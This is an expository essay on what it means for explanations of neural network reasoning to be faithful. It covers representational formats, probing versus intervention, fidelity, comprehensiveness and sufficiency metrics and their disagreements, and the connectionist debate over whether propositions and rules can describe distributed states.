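# Faithfulness of explanations of neural network reasoning across different representational formats

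## Explanations, formats and the internal states of a neural network

The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it is true of the process that produced an output. In a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image classifiers, that process is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. People almost always explain a network's behaviour in another format, such as a rule, a short program, sentences of reasoning or a labelled diagram. These formats use words, conditions and arrows, which the network does not contain, at least not in that form. To check such an explanation, one must first decide what it would mean for a sentence or a rule to be true of a list of numbers.

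The problem is older than language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work from the 1980s in which Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread one concept over many units. It also describes attempts in the 1990s to rewrite recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) as finite-state machines.

### How a network gets from input to output

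A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple function f, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result, f(Wx + b), is the input to the next layer. The last layer's result is the network's output, which for an image classifier is one score per label. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. Nobody sets the weights by hand or decides what the numbers in the middle layers should represent. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the network holds at one layer while it processes an input.

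A language model works on text, which a preliminary step cuts into tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. Nearly all current models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of them that Barez and colleagues still follow. The model starts from a stored vector for each token, its embedding. This is the first value of a running vector at that token's position, the residual stream. Every layer reads the running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is already at the position. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

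after attention = old vector + attention(old vector)

new vector = after attention + MLP(after attention)

It follows that the running vector at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of everything that the layers so far have added.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the model Gaperon has 32 layers and a running vector of 4,096 numbers at each position. Attention in such a model reaches only backwards, so only the last position has access to the whole text. In a step called unembedding, a final matrix turns the last position's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The program uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and starts again. To choose one token after a ten-token prompt, Gaperon's layers produce about 1.3 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

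Elhage and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect each of the 4,096 numbers to have a meaning of its own. If one rotated the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, every number would change but the model would behave exactly as before. Neurons inside the MLPs are a more natural unit, but Barez and colleagues report that they often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other patterns in activations that they take to stand for one property of the input or the computation.

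An intermediate state is anything a system computes between input and output and then uses. Examples include activations, tokens that a model writes and later reads back, and images that a model generates on the way to an answer. It is surprisingly hard to check whether a system uses what it computes.

### One fact in four formats

A format is the kind of structure in which information is stated or held. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr claimed that any representation makes some information explicit at the expense of other information, which may then be quite hard to recover. His example was the number thirty-seven, which is written as 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary. Arabic numerals make a number's decomposition into powers of ten explicit, so it is easy to see whether the number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two. The reverse is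 true of binary, which makes the decomposition into powers of two explicit.

In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo distinguish what a representation is about (its content) from the state that carries it (its vehicle), and both from its format. They define format by the values the carrying states can take and by how a change in one state limits the values of others. Together, these properties determine what a system can do with the information and how efficiently. In one of their examples, female baboons keep track of who outranks whom in troops of several dozen. If a baboon's brain stored the ranking as something like a list of sentences, one change of rank would mean correcting many of them. If it used something like a tree diagram, moving one branch would change all the relations together. Elisabeth Camp argued that baboons use the tree-like format.

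The same exercise works for a fact about geography.

| Format | The fact | Makes explicit | Leaves to be worked out | Has no room for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Dallas is in Texas. | Two places, the relation between them, and that this is a claim | What follows from it together with other facts, such as which capital goes with Dallas | Degree or similarity, unless further words add them |
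| Rule | If the city is Dallas, then the state is Texas. | A step to take | The way back, from Texas to its cities | Partial matches: the condition holds or it fails |
| Graph | A node "Dallas" with an arrow to a node "Texas" | Neighbours, and so the routes that pass through the fact | What the arrow means, unless it has a label | Anything that falls between two nodes |
| Vector | (2, 0, 0.5) | Amounts | Which directions stand for what | A mark that separates a claim from a mere association |

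The vector (2, 0, 0.5) is invented and much too short to be realistic, but it shows the main differences between vectors and sentences. In this example, the direction (1, 0, 0) stands for Texas, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for Oklahoma and (0, 0, 1) for California. We measure how much of each direction the vector contains by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The result is 2 for Texas, 1.2 for Oklahoma and 0.5 for California. The vector thus represents several candidates at once, each to a degree. It also represents similarity, because the directions for Texas and Oklahoma overlap. A writer could put all this into sentences, but would need a separate one for each degree and each similarity.

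This vector is exactly 2 parts Texas plus 0.5 parts California. It contains no Oklahoma, but its reading for Oklahoma is 1.2 because Oklahoma overlaps with Texas. Someone who saw only the 1.2 could not tell that it came from Texas.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features that people can label more easily, and graphed which features influenced which. After they grouped related features by hand, the graph showed one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", alongside a more direct path. The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" means that, on this prompt, activity in the first group of features raised activity in the second. The claim that Dallas is in Texas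 is the reader's interpretation of that arrow.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is incomplete. It contains uninterpreted "error nodes" for the part of each activation that the features fail to reproduce, and the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A one-sentence explanation can also leave out information. In another of their cases, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet. The sentence "The model plans to end on *rabbit*" describes the outcome fairly but omits the second candidate.

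Sentences, rules and graphs may not be the right list of formats for a network's internal states. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo restrict their account to internal states and warn against modelling these on public representations like maps and sentences. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* describes networks that come close to combining parts systematically, as a language does, through a mesh of soft constraints that has no clear public counterpart. But an explanation is public, so it has to express internal states in the kind of format that Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo warn against modelling them on.

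### Reading an activation and changing it

A researcher can do two basic things with an activation: read information out of it, or change it and see what happens.

Researchers usually read a network's activations with a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a chosen property. Suppose the property is whether a prompt concerns a city in Texas. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand prompts about cities, stores the activation h from one layer and position for each prompt, and labels it as Texas or not. A fitting procedure then finds weights w and a constant b that make the score w·h + b high for Texas and low otherwise. If the score also sorts new prompts correctly, the activation contains information about whether the city is in Texas, in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

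An intervention changes an activation while the model is running. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) examines the direction in activations that separates one output language from another, using two common interventions. Steering adds a multiple α of a direction d to an activation h, so that h becomes h + αd. Ablation removes the activation's component along d, measured from a reference point μ, so that h becomes h − ((h − μ)·d)d. Here d has length one and μ is normally the average activation. Any large enough change to the activations may disturb a model, so the steering is repeated with random directions of the same size.

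Ablating one feature can also distort the reading for another when their directions overlap. In the toy vector, with μ set to zero, removing Oklahoma gives (1.28, −0.96, 0.5), which lowers the reading for Texas from 2 to 1.28.

Another kind of intervention swaps one concept for another. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for an intermediate step than the graph alone, because they made the swap in the original model and the answer changed to the one the two-step account predicts.

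A probe cannot provide that kind of evidence. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation. The probe's weights are fitted to the researcher's labels, while the model's later layers read the activation through their own matrices. Suppose these layers read the activation h only through a matrix R, and R maps the direction d to zero. Then R(h + αd) = Rh for every α. A probe along d can therefore be perfectly accurate even though moving the activation along d changes nothing the model does. Such unused information is to be expected in a transformer because, as Elhage and colleagues note, whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it.

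*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a mismatch in both directions between the information probes can decode from activations and the activations that affect a model's answer. It studied vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, such replacements changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count there. The middle-layer result is the bigger problem for anyone who relies on probes, because it means a state can affect the answer even when a probe scores poorly on it. Intervention alone is also incomplete, because it shows that a state affects the answer but not what information the state contains.

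For language models, the evidence so far is more piecemeal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations from a true-or-false task into features and ranked them twice, once by the weight a probe gave them and once by how strongly the model's margin between "True" and "False" responded to each. Many features that the probe relied on did little to drive the answer, though a subset influenced both the probe and the answer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered one bit about the truth without error, but steering along the same direction had no effect in two variants of a model. In one of them, none of 1,000 answers was truthful at any strength tested. However, the steering was at most 8.6 percent of the activation's typical length, so the null result is weak evidence about larger strengths.

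Steering a model along a direction that a probe can read sometimes changes the model's output. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a probe to predict how much text a model had still to write, then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the probe's direction on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Every setting changed the length of the answers, but at two of the three layers tested, only one mild setting changed it in the intended direction and left the text reasonably intact. Stronger steering also shortened the answers, but produced text that the unsteered model would have been very unlikely to write. Those shorter answers may show only that the steering disrupted the model. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining readout and steering as a stricter test than either alone, which seems right, provided that researchers also report the strength of the steering and the damage it does.

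### The question in its exact form

When a neural network processes an input, it produces a series of states, each a collection of vectors computed by arithmetic from the earlier states. An explanation of this process uses terms such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin", and makes claims about how one leads to the next. Because these terms are not themselves parts of the network's states, someone has to supply a correspondence that specifies which activations count as "Texas" and which as "California". For any process explained in terms different from its own states, what must be true of the correspondence, and of the steps on each side, for the explanation to describe the process correctly and not just reach the same answers?

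## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) take faithfulness to mean how accurately an explanation describes the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, but they point out that the field has no consistent formal definition of it. They ask what a reasoning process is and how two such processes could be compared. Without answers to these questions, researchers often measure something easier, such as whether people find the explanation convincing or whether it predicts the model's outputs, though an explanation can do both and still misdescribe the reasoning process.

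### Plausibility and usefulness

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, for example when developers train a separate component on human-written explanations and have it explain a model's decisions. The training rewards text that resembles what a person would say, whether or not it reflects how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The judge may believe that the model based its prediction on the stated reasons, which could be worse than having no explanation.

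They therefore reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject tests that rely on the correct answers, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as another property, and an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlights would look sensible only when the answer was right. But the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

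### Fidelity, and one function with two explanations

Fidelity is the rate at which an explanatory model gives the same outputs as the network it explains. It is easy to measure when the explanation is something one can run, such as a decision tree. Using fidelity to measure faithfulness requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on this assumption.

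A small circuit from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows that this is false. The circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It compares input 1 with input 2, and input 3 with input 4, writing 1 for "equal" and 0 for "different". It then compares the two results in the same way to produce the output.

Now suppose someone instead explains this circuit by pairing input 1 with input 3 and input 2 with input 4.

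| Inputs 1 to 4 | Results of comparing (1,2) and (3,4) | Output | Results of comparing (1,3) and (2,4) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

The outputs agree on all 16 possible inputs. A comparison gives 0 exactly when its pair contains an odd number of ones. The final output is therefore 1 when both pairs contain an odd number of ones or both contain an even number, which makes the total even. The total does not depend on how the inputs are paired.

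The intermediate values differ on the eight inputs where input 2 and input 3 are unequal. On 1, 1, 0, 0, the circuit computes two matches, while the explanation with the other pairing gives two mismatches. That explanation has perfect fidelity but is wrong about the circuit's intermediate values. A program that counted the ones and checked whether the count was even would also have perfect fidelity.

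Two systems that carry out the same steps on the same input will give the same output, unless the steps involve chance. So if an explanation of the whole process leads to a different output from the network's, it contains a mistake somewhere. But matching the network's output, even on every possible input, does not show that the explanation has the steps right.

### What an explanation can be faithful to

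Sorting is a more familiar example of one function that several methods can compute. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, whereas merge sort splits the list, sorts the parts and merges them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses these two algorithms to distinguish a function from the methods that compute it. It also discusses the view that bubble sort is the same method when it runs on two different makes of computer, although what makes two physical processes carry out the same method is still debated.

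An explanation can describe the input-output function, the algorithm that computes it, or the physical mechanism that carries out the algorithm.

| Object | A claim about the circuit | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The output is 1 when an even number of inputs are 1. | A single input with a different output |
| Algorithm | The circuit compares input 1 with input 2, and input 3 with input 4. | Different comparisons, even if all outputs stay the same |
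| Mechanism | A particular gate on the chip compares inputs 1 and 2. | A different gate in that role, even if all steps stay the same |

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the relation between these levels as a pair of many-to-one maps. Two systems in the same physical state are also in the same algorithmic state and compute the same function, but systems that compute the same function can use different algorithms, and systems in the same algorithmic state can differ physically. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) notes that infinitely many algorithms agree with any given algorithm over a finite set of inputs, which makes computing the same function the weakest kind of equivalence between algorithms.

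Researchers usually treat a neural network's weights and activations as the mechanism and ignore the hardware. The algorithm can also be described at several levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. Someone who calls an explanation faithful has to say which of these descriptions it is supposed to match.

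### True of the model, wrong about the world

If a model is wrong about its subject, a faithful explanation of the model will describe the mistake. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) studied this in *Evolving Explanations* using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit a set of data. The language model Llama 3 8B described each formula in words, and a second copy of it tried to reconstruct the formula from the description. The researchers then compared the two formulas on 200 sampled inputs and accepted the description as faithful if the largest gap between their outputs was at most 2 percent of the standard deviation of the target values.

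On one dataset with a trigonometric pattern, the formulas fitted the data badly, with an R² between 0.12 and 0.30. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) Yet 90 percent of the 50 runs on this dataset ended with a faithful description. On another dataset, the formulas fitted much better, with an R² of at least 0.70, but only 62 percent of runs ended with a faithful description.

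These pass rates need careful interpretation because a formula that accounts for little of the variation in the data usually varies little itself, so a tolerance scaled to the data is more forgiving for it. Also, the second copy could recover the coefficients only if the description contained them, and some descriptions may have been little more than the formula written out in words. Still, a description can match a bad formula. In a third dataset, the search settled on the product x₁·x₂, although the data came from a longer formula with two more variables. All 50 runs described the product faithfully, but a reader would have learned nothing from them about the missing variables.

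Surrogates, simpler models built to imitate a network, raise the same issue. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. This surrogate matched the network closely, with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's was only 0.67. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78, so anyone who wanted a simple model of insurance costs would have done better to fit it to the costs than to the network's predictions.

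The shortfall is larger than one would expect. A linear fit to a good network's predictions should be close to a linear fit to the data, unless the network's errors follow a linear pattern. This network probably had such an error, and the surrogate reproduced it. If so, the surrogate worked as intended, since it was meant to match the network, including its errors.

### Completeness

An explanation can be true and still leave a lot out. "The circuit compares input 1 with input 2" is true of the circuit above, but it omits the other comparison and what happens to the results. Completeness is the degree to which an explanation covers everything in the process that matters to the output. Some of the literature instead uses both "completeness" and "fidelity" as synonyms of faithfulness (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

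The symbolic-regression test conflates faithfulness with completeness. Mayrhuber and colleagues had their model describe each formula at up to five levels of detail, starting with the overall trend and stopping as soon as a description passed. Of the successful runs, 4.8 percent passed at the first level and another 63.3 percent at the second, where the description names each term and the direction of its effect. A statement of the trend that fails this test may still be true, but it does not contain enough information for anyone to rebuild the formula.

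An explanation can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. In the United States, a lender who refuses an application must state the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues quote an official interpretation that forbids leaving any of them out. Without such a rule, a lender could list minor factors that its model did score and omit the one that decided the case.

### Degrees of faithfulness and the range of inputs

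Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers tend to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and then refute an explanation method with a counterexample. They expect such refutations always to succeed, because an explanation approximates the model's process and loses information, so it must differ from that process on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and regions of the input space.

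The argument does not hold in general, because an explanation can omit information without being false. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network that the four-input circuit describes exactly, even though the circuit leaves out most of the network's numbers. For ordinarily trained networks, however, the conclusion looks right. Eshbaugh trained a second network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² with the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but only 0.289 in the bottom tenth, a difference that a single fidelity figure would hide.

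The circuit shows why the range matters for algorithms as well as outputs. When inputs 2 and 3 are equal, the two pairings give the same intermediate values. A researcher who tested only those eight input combinations could record every value inside the circuit and still not know which pairing it used.

Sometimes the range of a good explanation is narrower than a whole task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for circuits in the language model GPT-2 small. A circuit in this sense is a subset of the model's internal connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. One of their tasks was agreement between subject and verb: "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb, "The books on the table" for a plural one. To score a circuit, they switch the input from the plural sentence to the singular one but let only the circuit's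 connections respond. All other connections keep the values they had for the plural sentence. The score compares how far the model's preference shifts towards singular verbs:

faithfulness = shift when only the circuit responds / shift in the full model

A value of 1 is ideal. The researchers then found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences written to different templates. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. An explanation that holds for one sentence pattern may therefore fail for a rewording that people would consider the same task. Scores for single sentences also need caution, because when the full model hardly shifts, the formula divides by a very small number and can give a decent circuit a terrible score.

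### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many explanations of language models simply mark some words of the input as the basis for the answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced two widely used measures for such a selection, which they call a rationale. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer on the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

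comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A high comprehensiveness score is good, because the model's confidence should fall when the words it relied on are removed. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because the model's confidence should stay about the same when it is given only the rationale. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative with 90 percent confidence. Its confidence falls to 30 percent without the words in the rationale, and to 85 percent with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05, which are both good scores.

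An explanation can be more plausible than another but score lower on faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of ranking the words in film reviews by importance. One used the model's attention weights, and the other used LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The attention ranking was more plausible, agreeing better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1). LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.187 against 0.129, compared with 0.058 for a random ranking).

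Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both rely on deleting words from a text. The result is unlike the texts the model learned from, so the model's confidence may fall because the input is unusual. Repeated words also cause problems. If a review uses the word "dreadful" twice and the rationale includes only one instance, deleting it may change nothing. The same rationale will then score poorly on comprehensiveness and well on sufficiency.

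Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, found that the language of an explanation affects both measures. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on logical inference, fact-checking and hate speech detection, using texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Each model had to give an answer, copy its evidence word for word from the text, and write an explanation either in the language of the text or in English. Because the evidence always stayed in the original language, the researchers could test it the same way in both conditions.

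They used versions of the measures that count changed answers. Comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which the answer changes when one masks the evidence, and sufficiency is the share in which it stays the same when one masks everything else. Higher values are better for both, whereas lower values were better under the original convention for sufficiency. Asking for English explanations lowered comprehensiveness in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, significantly in 19, and raised sufficiency in all 24. For Qwen on Hindi inference problems, comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 to 0.461 and sufficiency rose from 0.253 to 0.387. Accuracy hardly changed.

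Banerjee and colleagues conclude that with English explanations, the models cite evidence that reads like a tidy summary but that the answer did not depend on. But asking for English explanations may simply make the answers less sensitive to masking, which would also fit the results. In the Hindi example, masking the evidence changed 72 percent of answers with Hindi explanations and 46 percent with English ones. Masking everything else changed 75 percent and 61 percent. In all 24 combinations, answers changed less often with English explanations, whichever part was masked. Masking the same number of random words in both conditions would help decide between the two interpretations.

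### Why tests disagree about one explanation

Taken alone, the rise in sufficiency would count as a gain in faithfulness and the fall in comprehensiveness as a loss. Such conflicts are common. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to written explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, the metrics disagreed on 48 percent of cases, close to the 50 percent expected from two coin tosses.

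Part of the reason is that the tests check different claims. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a model with four features, each on or off, and a score of 20 when all are on. Switching off feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and switching off feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. They compare three explanations, each a list of four importance values, by comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when the values are used as predictions of the four drops. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the two features with the highest values.

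| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest, and none of them is wrong. Switching off feature 1 while the other three are on lowers the score by 12 points, and the explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the drop from switching off each feature alone. But features 1 and 2 by themselves produce a score of only 1 out of 20, because feature 1 has its effect in combination with other features. The 12-point drop therefore doesn't show that features 1 and 2 are enough to produce the model's score, and here they are not.

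Tests can also differ in the altered inputs they use and in how they combine the results into one number. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves all these choices open, and that they have to be made based on what the explanation is for. Such choices can matter a lot, as in the rules on loan refusals, which give lenders two example methods for finding the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and the two methods could give different principal reasons for the same refusal.

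All the tests in their analysis use only a model's scores on original and altered inputs. The two pairings of the four-input circuit give identical outputs on every input, so no test of this kind can show which pairing a network uses. To find out, a researcher has to look at the intermediate states and decide which of them, if any, represents "input 1 equals input 2".

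## Whether propositions and symbols can describe distributed states

A researcher who looks inside a network for a state that represents "input 1 equals input 2" assumes that such a state exists. A distributed network may not have one, because many units together represent each thing and each unit helps to represent many things. Philosophers and cognitive scientists debated this from the late 1980s, when small trained networks, which they called connectionist models, began to compete with symbol-processing programs as models of the mind. They mostly wanted to know what it would mean for people if brains worked like such networks, but much of the argument is about the networks themselves, so it also bears on whether a sentence or a rule can correctly describe a network.

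### Beliefs as separate causes

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if a certain kind of connectionist model is right about human memory, then there are no beliefs. They do not argue that the models are right, and they expect some readers to reject the models on the grounds that people obviously have beliefs.

Their first premise is about propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or remembering that something is the case. They argue that in everyday explanations, people assume these attitudes are separate from one another, each have a meaning, and can each cause other attitudes and behaviour. They call these assumptions propositional modularity.

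Beliefs are separate in the sense that a person can lose one and keep the rest. Henry, for example, wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs also have meaning, and we generalise over them by what they are about. For example, people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby.

In their example for causation, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying, and we normally assume that there is a fact about which one he used. The explanation "He worked it out from the train" can therefore be false even if Clouseau does believe that the train is out of service.

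Older computer models of memory fit this description. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A researcher can delete one node without changing the rest, or check whether a particular search activated it.

### Seventeen propositions in one set of weights

The other main premise is that some networks store propositions without having any states of this kind. To illustrate this, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions, ten true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

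Such a network has 73 adjustable weights and biases. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, so judging it uses 32 of the 64 weights in the first layer and all nine of the other weights and biases. The network also uses each of these 41 numbers to judge other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network represents "Dogs have fur" in particular, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of that proposition played a causal role in an answer.

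Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but they saw no systematic relation between the differences and the added proposition. Networks trained on other, slightly different lists would also differ from these two. All of them could store the information that dogs have fur, yet their weights and units would have nothing in common that could be stated in a scientific law. In everyday psychology, by contrast, the people who believe that dogs have fur are a group about which one can generalise.

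The input codes contain an exception, however. None of the first 16 propositions uses input units 9 and 10, but "Fish have eggs" uses both. The eight weights that lead from these units therefore affect only the answer about eggs. Suitable values for these weights could add the proposition to Network A, or remove it from Network B, without changing the other 16 answers. This is an accident of the coding and would not have happened with "Cats have legs". It doesn't show that beliefs in general are separable, but it shows that a separable state is easy to overlook in a table of weights.

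### Objections to the argument

Some critics said that networks this small could not be serious models of memory because they would not scale up or draw inferences. Ramsey and colleagues reply that Network A generalised: it classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was in its training set. Their claim is also only about what follows if such models are correct, so showing that the models are wrong would not refute it.

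Others deny that everyday psychology assumes anything about internal machinery. Perhaps "He worked it out from the train" only describes what Clouseau would have concluded if he had thought the train was running. But in this case he would have reached the same conclusion from his belief about the hotel. What he would have done does not settle which belief he used, so the explanation does seem to be about something inside him.

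One can also accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but he did not show that the planets did not exist. The philosopher William Lycan, whom Ramsey and colleagues quote, was willing to give up much of the everyday theory of belief and still say that beliefs exist. Ramsey and colleagues object that, on a view this liberal, phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would also exist and would be oxygen. They admit that it is a judgement call how wrong a theory must be before we should say that the things it describes do not exist.

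The objections that matter most for explaining networks concern the premise about separate states. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody could find the sentence by looking, yet a user can still erase that sentence alone. A network could have a similar hidden code. Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to their critics to show that such a code is likely to exist.

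Several critics proposed looking for beliefs in a network's activations. When Network A judges "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, so the point may be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it until now, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time, and that pattern disappears with its input.

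The critics then suggested that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, much as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when it is dry. But in Network A, the same weights are responsible for all these dispositions, so one cannot say that the disposition for the train was active while the one for the hotel was idle, as the Clouseau case requires.

These are good replies if the question is what a belief is. They are weaker if the aim is to explain how a network reached one answer, because that requires only states that are present during the run. The point about one pattern at a time is also less decisive than it sounds, since a single vector can have several components, as the toy vector for Dallas did. In the swap experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, the "Texas" features were separable, meaningful and causal. But "Texas" is a concept and not a proposition,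 and the fact that Dallas is in Texas is presumably stored in the weights, which the experiment did not change.

### Rules as approximations

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguishes a conceptual level, which uses the concepts people consciously apply to a task, from a subconceptual level of individual units and their connections. He accepts that symbolic rules describe reasonably well how a person deliberately follows instructions. For intuitive processing, such as perception or fluent speech, he hypothesizes that a complete, formal and precise description is generally possible only at the subconceptual level, so that a description in concepts would generally be incomplete, informal or approximate.

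He borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn to show why. Subtracting a network's representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee should leave a representation of coffee, which includes features such as hot liquid, burnt odour, and brown liquid touching porcelain. If one starts with a can of coffee instead, other features replace the porcelain. The resulting coffee vectors differ, but they are similar enough for the network to treat them alike in many ways. Context therefore changes the coffee vector itself, whereas the word "coffee" stays the same whatever words surround it.

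A small network that Smolensky built with Mary Riley shows what an approximate rule can look like. It answers questions about one electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance goes up. One set of units represents whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same. Each unit in a second set represents a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. The two sets influence each other, and the units change their values hundreds of times before the network settles on an answer.

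Nobody wrote Ohm's law into the network as a rule. Yet if the problem has exactly one solution and the network has unlimited time, it always finds the answer that follows from the law. It also settles the parts of the solution in essentially the same order as a symbolic program would apply its rules. Given contradictory information, however, the network violates Ohm's law and satisfies as many of its constraints as it can, while a rigid rule system might deduce anything at all. With too little time, the network sometimes settles on a wrong answer.

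The statement "the network applies Ohm's law" thus predicts the network's answers perfectly in one range of conditions and fails outside it. Smolensky compares symbolic models to classical mechanics and subsymbolic ones to quantum mechanics. The symbolic description is approximate, and the theory of the network should explain where and why the approximation holds. I think "approximately" means nothing unless these limits are stated, because otherwise one could excuse every failed prediction as a limit of the approximation.

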